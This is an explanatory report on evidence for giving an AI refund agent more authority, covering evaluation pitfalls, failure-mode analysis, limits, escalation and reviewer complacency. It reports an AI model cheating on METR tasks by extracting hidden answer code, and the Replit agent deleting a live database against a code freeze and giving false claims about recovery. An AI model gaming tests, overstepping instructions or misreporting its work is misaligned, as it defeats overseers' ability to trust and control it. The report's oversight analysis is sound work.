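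This number measures independence, not accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, which raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better. The researchers recommend measuring the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on their votes. The retailer could use a few hundred expert-checked refunds.

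*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge model made correlated errors. It suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement between the human raters, but its data can't show which are responsible. If the raters disagree, some of the apparent shared errors may be cases where the human label is doubtful.

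The bias also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a GPT judge and a Gemini judge did not consistently favor models from their own families. The paper used the lower of the two scores for each example, so neither judge could inflate a result alone. The retailer could similarly require two judges to approve a refund.

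Judge models have other problems when the retailer uses them to compare two candidate systems. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 such judgments from four families of open models. Every family favored its own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs, so the retailer has to run each comparison in both orders. A judge model therefore seems best suited to choosing which refunds a person should look at, and its pass rate alone is poor evidence for a promotion.

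### Errors in the answer key

The test can also be wrong. The Princeton study left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on the full set and on the 26 clean tasks, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. The agents also looked better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve.

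Careful checking doesn't always find such errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

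OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this round.

Scores on the same benchmark were also too high because models had evidently trained on some of the problems or their published solutions. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but according to NeuronFeed, the company's later audit found that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too.

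The retailer's answer key is its clerks' past decisions. If 3% of those are wrong, a system that is right 99% of the time will score only about 96%. The score can also be too high, which is worse. If clerks have always wrongly refunded bundles at list price and the system learned from their decisions, its refunds at list price will count as correct. Reviewing only the cases where the system and the key disagree, as OpenAI's audit did in effect, would never find these errors.

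### How the scoring rule decides the result

Even with a correct answer key, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

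| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

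A refund test can have the same problem. Suppose that in 1,000 test cases the system pays the right amount and follows the rules in 950, pays the right amount but skips a required identity check in 30, and gets 20 wrong. Its success rate is 95% if the 30 count as failures, 97.9% if the retailer excludes them, and 98% if they count as successes. They should count as failures, since the retailer is deciding whether to trust the system to act within its rules. The retailer should choose the counting rule before the test, because a manager who wants the system to be given more authority could otherwise choose the rule that gives the highest rate.

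### Effective challenge

Banks call the kind of scrutiny that would prevent this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US banking agencies issued in April 2026 as SR 26-2, describes it as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, but none of these requirements is specific to older kinds of model.

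For the retailer, expertise means knowing the refund policy and being able to read the system's records. The supplier has the technical knowledge but also wants to sell, and the project team wants to launch. An analyst in the finance department might have both expertise and independence, but her review has no effect if she finds the bundle errors and the launch goes ahead anyway. Standing is probably the easiest of the three to neglect, because a company can appoint a reviewer without giving that person the power to delay a promotion.

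Under the guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewers' position in the organisation, so a separate department isn't essential. This helps small firms, but a reviewer who reports to the project's manager will find it hard to stay objective.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor should be more independent than any employee, but this depends on the terms of the audit. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI's staff would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same approval requirement applied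 to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By the standard of effective challenge, METR clearly had the expertise, but its independence depended partly on OpenAI's goodwill and it had no power to stop a release.

One reasonable objection to outside audits is their cost. OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems, just over a quarter of one benchmark, required at least 828 expert reviews. A retailer's audit can be much smaller. If a refund takes five minutes to check, a random sample of 300 takes 25 hours, and the retailer can reserve outside audits for the kinds of action where errors are expensive.

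Giving auditors enough access to the system is a harder problem. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, but METR still says that some questions about whether models are learning to evade monitoring require deep access to a developer's internal systems. A retailer's auditor would get far less from the supplier. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to validate what they buy, partly by comparing outputs with real outcomes. The retailer can make the same comparison because it owns the refund cases and payment records. This can show whether the system handles these refunds correctly, but provides little evidence of why, or of how it would handle different cases.

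The most serious objection to an outside audit is that the company under audit usually pays the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to find few problems, and a lenient audit may be worse than none if it persuades the retailer to stop looking for them. The auditor will always depend on fees, but the problem is smaller if it draws the sample, fixes the scoring rules in advance, reports to the board instead of the project team, and can publish its findings without approval. An internal reviewer who can delay the launch is probably enough for £20 refunds, but an outside audit on those terms looks worth the money before the system changes anyone's bank details unaided.

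## Known failure modes and the cost of errors

An audit might confirm that the refund system decides 98% of cases correctly, but the retailer also needs to know what kinds of error make up the other 2%, what causes each kind, and how much each costs.

### Finding the failure modes

A failure mode is a way of going wrong, such as refunding a bundled item at list price. The easiest way to find failure modes is to read the errors that testers and clerks have already caught. Someone describes each error in a sentence, then sorts the errors into groups, which form an error taxonomy.

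Grouping failures by cause is more useful than grouping them by effect, because a remedy has to act on the cause. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five harmful outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. This is a reasonable checklist of what to look for, but "erroneous actions" covers both a misread photograph and an outdated refund policy, which need separate fixes.

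In one of the framework's case studies, Cyber Sierra, a compliance company, found that its questionnaire-answering agent made mistakes when it drew on expired documents. The company labelled documents by version and expiry date so that only current ones reached the agent. In another, Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance, and found that it often included personal details the application didn't need. Its reasoning logs suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, but testers can check a suspected cause by removing it and running the case again.

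Reviewing past errors finds only the failures that have already happened. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from the design. A team goes through each step of the process and asks how it could fail, what would follow and what would reveal the failure. The team then scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and, traditionally, multiplies the three. The result can mislead because failures of very different severity can get the same score. A wrong change of bank details might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and a clumsy draft reply 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, although the first is more urgent. The retailer should therefore rank failures by severity first.

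Fault injection tests the team's guesses by breaking something on purpose. The Princeton researchers did this by making a fifth of tool calls fail. The retailer should test its controls as well as the system, for example by submitting a £51 refund with the system's credentials and checking that the payment software rejects it. IMDA similarly recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment.

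Near misses are errors that a person or a control stopped in time. Every wrong proposal that a clerk rejects is a near miss, as is every payment that the £50 cap blocks. They provide evidence about expensive failures without anyone losing the money, but only if staff record them. Clerks are more likely to report near misses if doing so takes seconds and nobody gets blamed, which is why aviation has long accepted such reports in confidence.

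### What it means to understand a failure

The retailer understands a failure mode when it knows the cause, the trigger, the frequency, the severity and the chance of detection, and has tested a response. The cause is the underlying fault, and the trigger is the event that turns it into an error. Here are three invented entries for the refund system:

| | Bundle overpayment | Duplicate payment | Faked damage photograph |
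|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system reads the list price and misses the discount | The system retries when it gets no confirmation | Unknown |
| Trigger | A customer returns one item from a bundle | The network fails just after a payment | A fraudster submits a convincing image |
| Frequency | 12 of 20 bundle requests a day | One payment in 5,000 | Unknown |
| Severity | £10 on average | Up to £50 | Up to £50 per claim, possibly repeated |
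| Detection | A price rule catches it before payment | Reconciliation finds it overnight | Rare |
| Tested response | Send bundles to clerks | Reject a second payment for the same request | None |

The bundle error is by far the most common of the three, but it need not delay a promotion, because clerks can handle bundles. Errors with photographs are a better reason to wait, or at least to have clerks keep handling claims that rest on a photograph. A written response counts as tested only once staff have carried it out and timed it.

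### When approval is worth its cost

A clerk's approval costs money on every case, but it saves money only when the system is wrong and the clerk notices. Let p be the system's error rate, r the cost of one review, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and L the loss from an uncaught error. Without review, the expected loss per case is pL. With review, the expected cost is r + p(1 − c)L. Review is therefore cheaper when

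r + p(1 − c)L < pL, or p > r/(cL)

Human review saves more than it costs when the system's error rate is above r/(cL). Suppose that for refunds above £50 a review costs £3 (r), clerks catch 60% of errors (c) and an uncaught error costs £200 on average (L). The break-even error rate is then 3/(0.6 × 200) = 2.5%. If the system gets 2% of these refunds wrong, each £3 review saves £2.40 on average, so the retailer would do better to let the system act alone. At 4%, each review saves £4.80 on average and is worth doing.

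For small refunds, where an error costs £35, the break-even error rate, above which review saves more than it costs, rises to 14.3%. At a 2% error rate, each £3 review would save an average of 42p. Review barely pays even for bundles, where the system is wrong 60% of the time, because each error costs £10 and the break-even rate is 50%. A price rule is much better value because it costs almost nothing to run.

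The formula assumes that the retailer knows p, that future cases will resemble past ones, and that clerks catch expensive errors as often as cheap ones. The result is sensitive to the clerks' catch rate. If they caught 75% of errors, the break-even error rate for the larger refunds would fall to 2%, the system's error rate in the example.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make no harmful mistakes of their own. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions, and each wrongful rejection costs £20, break-even rises to about 2.7%. The cost of delay belongs in r. L should include complaints, staff time and lost customers, minus whatever the retailer recovers later. Because the formula uses averages, it assumes that the retailer can absorb a run of above-average losses.

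### Rare, irreversible and correlated losses

For rare errors, the retailer can't measure p well enough to use the formula. For example, the break-even error rate for changing a trade customer's bank details just before a £20,000 refund is 0.025%, or one error in 4,000. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, so it would need 12,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below break-even. At five such changes a day, this would take more than six years, and the retailer will have replaced the model long before then.

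Some losses are also too large to judge by their average. Suppose each action has a one in ten million chance of causing a £20 million loss that bankrupts the retailer. The expected loss is £2 per action and a review saves £1.20 of it, so by the formula a £3 review isn't worth buying. But at 1,000 unreviewed actions a day, the retailer has a 3.6% chance of going bankrupt each year. Averaging treats the loss as one that later profits can offset, but a bankrupt retailer has no later profits. Leaking customers' addresses is a similar problem, because no later gain makes the addresses private again.

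Correlated errors can occur all at once without changing the average error rate. A faulty policy update that makes all 1,000 decisions wrong on one day in fifty produces a 2% error rate, the same as 20 unrelated errors every day, but the bad day costs £35,000 at once. The clerks' catch rate also won't stay at 60%. They might notice the pattern after a few cases and stop the system, or they might have read the same faulty policy and approve everything.

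### Severity and reversibility

For losses like these, the retailer has to consider how severe an error could be and whether anyone could undo it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) uses both factors to decide how closely to monitor an agent. Its third factor is the agent's affordances, which are what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. The report classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. By that standard even a £35 refund is irreversible, so the retailer can't decide on reversibility alone.

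Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, combines the two in an opinion article for the Financial Express. The refund examples in this table are additions to her scheme:

| Consequence of an error | Hard to reverse | Easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| High | A person authorises the action (changing bank details) | The system acts within limits if detection and rollback are robust (updating the refund policy file) |
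| Low | Narrow permissions and checks before the action (a £35 refund) | The system acts alone within tested limits (tagging a complaint by type) |

Wipro has a commercial interest in companies adopting such systems, and the article contains no data. But Arun makes the important point that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm it caused.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, an engineer approves the fix first. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos considers errors in the first group fully reversible,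 with no lasting damage. That seems doubtful for access requests. If the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to a salary file, an administrator can withdraw it in a minute, but the employee may already have read the salaries.

### Limits on authority

The retailer can also reduce the size of the loss. A value limit caps each refund, a volume limit caps the number per day, and a speed limit caps the number per minute. Permissions determine which systems the agent can change. If refunds are capped at £50 each and two per minute, and staff can stop the system within 30 minutes, the agent can wrongly pay out at most £50 × 2 × 30 = £3,000. The 30 minutes has to be counted from the first wrong payment, so it includes the time staff take to notice the problem.

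IMDA recommends limits on an agent's tools, its freedom to plan its own steps, and what it can affect if it malfunctions. Like Reavis, it prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions. One of its examples is the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the company caps what the agent can transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware that processes the agent's actions blocks any that the agent isn't authorized to take and logs the attempt.

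Reducing the loss also reduces the evidence that a promotion needs. With £3 reviews that catch 60% of errors, the numbers are:

| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Clean test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| £35 | 14.3% | 21 |
| £200 | 2.5% | 120 |
| £2,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| £20,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 |

If the retailer caps total refunds to a newly changed bank account at £200 until a person confirms the change, it needs about 120 clean cases instead of 12,000. Both figures are minimums that assume errors are independent, and the retailer needs more cases if the test finds any mistakes. It would also learn very little about bundles or fraud from 21 clean cases.

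An undo procedure also reduces the loss, if it works. A delay can sometimes create one. For example, the retailer could hold each change of bank details for two days and notify the customer at their old contact address, which would give the real customer time to object.

IMDA acknowledges that some risk remains after all this. It leaves each organisation to judge whether that risk is tolerable and sets no numerical threshold.

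### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language instructions, deleted a live database that its user had told it not to change. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, who was posting about his experiment with the agent. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

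Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. The project's instruction file also required permission for every change, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. A query that made the database look empty seems to have prompted the agent to run a command that altered it. The agent's output attributed this to panic. That explanation deserves little weight, especially since the agent also produced false statements about whether the data could be recovered.

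The agent could delete live data because the application used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits that it had never considered this possibility. Removing the agent's permission to write to live data would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for running the command. A cap on the number of commands would not have helped, because a single command deleted the data. The agent had already been instructed to get approval, but no software enforced the instruction. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin tried another freeze two days later, and the agent broke it within seconds.

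Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads from a copy of the live database and can't modify the original. Changes to the live database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the application and approves them, and the publishing software flags any that could remove data. A user could still lose data by approving a change carelessly.

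Lemkin recovered his data by trying a rollback, although the agent's output had described a rollback as impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, which Lemkin's account contradicts. Rehearsing a rollback beforehand would have spared him from relying on the agent to know whether it would work. A rehearsal would also reveal the side effects of restoring. On Replit today, restoring a backup replaces the current data, and the user needs help from Replit's support staff to get the replaced data back.

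Most of the details come from one customer's posts and screenshots, although Masad confirmed the deletion. A single case can't show how often agents do this, but even without knowing the rate, the retailer can decide that a refund agent shouldn't be able to delete the order database.

### Failures nobody has listed

No list of failure modes is ever complete, but statisticians can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next error is to be of a new type. The chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of errors reviewed. If 200 reviewed errors include six types that appeared only once, about 3% of future errors will be of a type not yet on the list. This assumes that the mix of errors stays the same, which it won't if fraudsters invent a new trick.

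One reply is that limits such as the £3,000 ceiling cap the loss whether the system misreads a policy, obeys a fraudster's hidden instruction or fails in a way nobody has thought of. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) disagree in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. They argue that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict.

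The retailer can set a limit without knowing what causes errors, but it still has to think of everything the system could damage. The £50 cap on refunds doesn't prevent a reply that includes another customer's address, or 1,000 wrongful refusals, which involve no refunds. The possible kinds of damage are much easier to list than the causes, because the damage depends on what the system can read, write and decide. The retailer can send all refusals to clerks and block the system's access to other customers' records, but it may still overlook something.

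Real-time failure detection is meant to catch failures that the limits miss. Partnership on AI defines it as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. Its report recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions, since no single check catches everything. For refunds, these checks might test the amount, raise an alarm if a payment runs twice, and halt the agent if refusals double within an hour.

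Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as deploying it, and that badly calibrated alarms can overwhelm staff or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes work most heavily. They cite Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first flagged. They also describe an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. At two £50 refunds a minute, a two-hour delay would cost the retailer up to £12,000, so the speed limit should depend on how quickly its staff can notice and stop a failure.

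## Escalation to people and the quality of their review

Limits and alarms reduce the harm from an error, but a person still has to decide the cases the system escalates. The retailer needs evidence that the right cases reach that person and that the person notices what is wrong with them.

### From trigger to feedback

Suppose a customer wants to return one pan from a discounted set of three. The trigger for escalation is a rule that flags the order as a bundle, stops the system from paying the refund and puts the case in a clerk's queue.

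When the system hands a case to a clerk, she needs the customer's message, any photograph, the price the customer actually paid, the relevant policy and the reason the system stopped. If she sees only "refund £12?", she has to look everything up again or click yes. She also needs to know what the system lacks, which is often a choice or a clarification rather than permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A yes-or-no button doesn't help a clerk who has to say which of two orders the customer meant.

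Each shift needs a named person who is responsible for the queue, since people tend to leave cases in a shared mailbox for somebody else. That person also needs enough time to review each case. At five minutes each, 200 escalated cases take almost 17 hours, but a single clerk with seven hours could give each case only about two minutes. The clerk must also be able to refuse a proposal without asking a manager or missing a target for closed cases.

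The retailer has to decide what happens when no clerk answers. If the software pays after 24 hours of silence, it is acting alone on the cases the clerks were too busy to read. It is better to hold the payment and, because the customer is still waiting, pass the case to a supervisor at the deadline.

The clerk then records a decision and a specific reason, such as "used the list price of a bundled item", because "rejected" alone does not help the retailer fix the fault. This feedback should go to the people who maintain the system and to whoever sets the triggers.

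The retailer should test the whole chain by submitting cases that ought to escalate and following them to the queue. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) report that they designed a router to escalate ambiguous questions but never built the escalation step. The router calculated a confidence score that no other software read, and it deferred none of its 30,240 decisions.

### Rules, confidence and unfamiliar input

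Rules are the simplest triggers, and the retailer already uses them to send bundles, refusals and refunds above £50 to clerks. Staff can explain a rule to a customer, but rules miss cases that nobody anticipated.

A confidence trigger escalates any case in which the system's stated confidence falls below a threshold. It can catch problems nobody has listed, but only if the system tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and the Princeton results on that were mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is mildly encouraging, although the company warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. With bundles, the trigger would miss a wrong price if the system reported 99% confidence in it.

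The retailer can also escalate cases unlike those in its test evidence, such as the first message in a new language or the first claim for a new product. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes automatically lowering the system's authority over a kind of task when uncertainty about unfamiliar input passes a limit. But the system can still get familiar-looking cases wrong.

In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja gave a small model ten ready-made database queries. For each question, the model could choose a query and fill in the details, or decline and leave the question to a slower reasoning model. It answered 39 of 40 naturally reworded questions and got one of those wrong (2.6%). The researchers then wrote 80 harder questions near the limits of what the queries could answer. The model declined all 13 that were completely out of scope. But it answered 50 of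 the 80 and got 13 of those wrong (26%). In nine of those errors, it chose the right query but filled in a wrong value.

A refund system might likewise recognise that a warranty question isn't a refund request, but still refund the wrong one of two kettles. The samples are small, and the 26% comes from questions the researchers deliberately made difficult. Still, the result suggests that a system needs checks on ordinary details, such as prices and order numbers, as well as a trigger for unfamiliar input.

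### Selective prediction

Selective prediction gives a system the option to decline cases. The system's coverage is the share of cases it handles itself, and its selective error rate is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Escalating more cases lowers coverage, and it also lowers the selective error rate if the trigger picks out the cases the system is more likely to get wrong.

Suppose the requests are harder in January, after the Christmas returns arrive, and the system gets 40 of the day's 1,000 cases wrong. The retailer ranks the cases from least to most confident and considers several thresholds. These figures are invented:

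| Cases escalated | Wrong cases among them | Coverage | Wrong cases the system keeps | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 40 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 14 | 95% | 26 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 22 | 90% | 18 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 30 | 80% | 10 | 1.25% |
| 400 | 36 | 60% | 4 | 0.7% |

Escalating more cases brings diminishing returns. Of the 50 cases where the system is least confident, 28% are wrong, compared with 16% of the next 50, 8% of the next 100 and 3% of the 200 after that. The retailer should keep escalating as long as the next group's error rate is above the break-even rate from the previous section, r/(cL). If a review costs £3, clerks catch 80% of errors and an error costs £35, break-even is 10.7%, so the retailer should escalate 100 cases. If an error costs £200, break-even falls to 1.9% and it should escalate 400. This assumes that clerks will review 400 cases as carefully as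 100, which they probably won't.

A badly chosen threshold can make a system discard right answers even when it ranks them first. Weber and Taneja also tried a simpler classifier, which ranked the right query first for all 53 questions that had one. With its threshold applied, the classifier declined 22 of the 23 questions it should have declined, but it also discarded 30% of the right answers. As with the system's instructions, the retailer should adjust the threshold on one set of past cases and test it on another.

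### Worse triggers and tired reviewers

Suppose the retailer escalates 200 cases, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones, and the clerks correct 24 of those 30. Sixteen errors remain, including six that the clerks reviewed but missed and ten that no person saw.

If E is the number of errors, s the share of them that the trigger escalates and c the share of escalated errors that people correct, the number remaining is

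E(1 − sc)

Here it is 40 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 16. Halving s does as much damage as halving c:

| | Wrong cases escalated | Corrected | Missed by clerks | Never seen by a person | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Worse trigger | 15 | 12 | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Tired clerks | 30 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 34 |

A worse trigger and tired clerks each leave 28 errors, but they need different fixes. Hiring more clerks won't catch the 25 errors that never reach them, and a better trigger won't help if tired clerks overlook the extra errors it sends them. Clerks can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the 170 correct cases in their queue, they add three or four errors a day.

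The audit sample is drawn from the 800 cases a day that no clerk saw, so it shows how well the trigger works, but the retailer needs other methods to measure the clerks. A 5% sample is 40 cases a day. In 20 working days, auditors would find about ten errors with the good trigger and about 25 with the worse one, so the retailer would need several weeks to tell the two apart with any confidence.

### Whether people catch errors

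Psychologists studied this problem long before language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed empirical studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. It found that people became complacent, monitoring a system less closely than its reliability warranted, when manual tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

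The review also found that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake when the aid is imperfect. A clerk makes an error of commission by paying a wrong refund because the system proposed it, and an error of omission by missing a fraud because the system didn't flag it. According to the review, training and instructions can't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Telling clerks to be careful, or having two of them look at a proposal together, is therefore a weak safeguard.

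In a more recent study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

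If the retailer's clerks caught errors at that rate, they would correct only four of the 30 wrong cases in their queue, and 36 of the day's 40 errors would remain. Clerks reviewing refunds would probably do better, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and comparing a refund with an order record may be easier than judging a technical command. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall after 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly also see more prompts. Anthropic published the study in support of an automated alternative, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Even so, a retailer that assumes its clerks catch 80% of errors should have some evidence for it.

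Anthropic's data on live use of Claude Code is consistent with inattention by users. They approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan that contains no mistake if they prefer another approach. But people probably read a plan more closely than the fiftieth request to run a command.

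### What a low correction rate means

A 97% approval rate would be appropriate if 97% of the commands were harmless. Weber and Taneja similarly point out that a low correction rate may mean either that the system is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. A low correction rate is therefore a dangerous reason to promote a system.

In the January example, clerks correct 24 of 200 escalated cases a day, or 12%. Suppose that by March they correct only six a day. If they still catch 80% of errors, the number of wrong cases in the daily queue has fallen from 30 to between seven and eight. But if the queue still contains 30 wrong cases, the clerks now catch only 20% of them. The correction rate is 3% either way, so the retailer has to measure the share of errors the clerks catch separately.

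The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to seed the queue with known ones. A supervisor mixes in cases with known mistakes, preferably real ones from the archive, with payment disabled. Airport security does the same when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If clerks catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Dividing the correction rate by the catch rate then estimates what share of escalated cases are wrong. With a correction rate of 3%, that is 3% divided by 0.8, or just under 4%.

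Fifty seeded cases take about four hours to review, which is a small workload if the retailer spreads them over a month. They must resemble natural errors, because an error as obvious as a £4,000 refund for a kettle tests almost nothing. Clerks should know that seeding happens but not which cases are seeded, and supervisors should use the results to adjust workloads before blaming individuals. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks but report no data on them. The Anthropic experiment is a test of this kind, with one seeded error per person.

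Blind second review measures how well clerks catch natural errors. Another clerk decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first clerk's decision or the system's proposal. Suppose the first clerk finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 of these are the same. The first clerk caught 16 of the second's 20, or 80%, which suggests about 24/0.8 = 30 errors in total. This method, much like the one ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives too low a total if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

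Clerks can disagree even when both are paying attention. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people blindly judged the same 60 test cases of a language-model application and agreed on 83.3%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.36, because their individual pass rates would have produced agreement on about 74% of cases by chance. A third person therefore has to settle the cases on which the retailer's clerks disagree, and some of those cases will reveal gaps in the policy.

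The software can also record how reviewers behave. Weber and Taneja propose three measures, taken for each reviewer and each kind of task:

- Time to decision
- Rejection rate
- How often the reviewer opens the supporting evidence

The paper treats approvals within seconds, evidence that nobody opens, and a whole quarter without a rejection as signs that human review is degrading. If these signs persist, the system it describes can no longer admit new automated procedures for that kind of task without a person's review. The paper reports no data on how well these signs predict missed errors.

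These measures cost the retailer almost nothing and can flag a possible problem between seeded tests. In January, a clerk who catches 80% of errors should make no corrections in only about one of every 600 runs of 50 cases. But the measures can mislead, because an experienced clerk may decide simple cases in seconds and a bored one can open a photograph without looking at it. If managers turn the rejection rate into a target, clerks will reject valid claims to meet it. The retailer should therefore follow up an unusual number with a seeded test before drawing a conclusion about the clerk.

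Changing the task may help more than watching the clerk. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of earlier experiments, reports that people rely less on a system's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The clerk's screen should therefore hide the system's proposal until she has decided, as in shadow running. This takes longer, so it suits cases where errors are serious. It also keeps clerks in practice at deciding.

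### When approval is not the safer setting

Adding human approval doesn't always make a system safer. If a person can only block actions, the extra check can't increase the number of harmful actions as long as everything else stays the same. In practice, other things change, and blocking an action can itself be an error, such as refusing a refund to a customer who was entitled to it.

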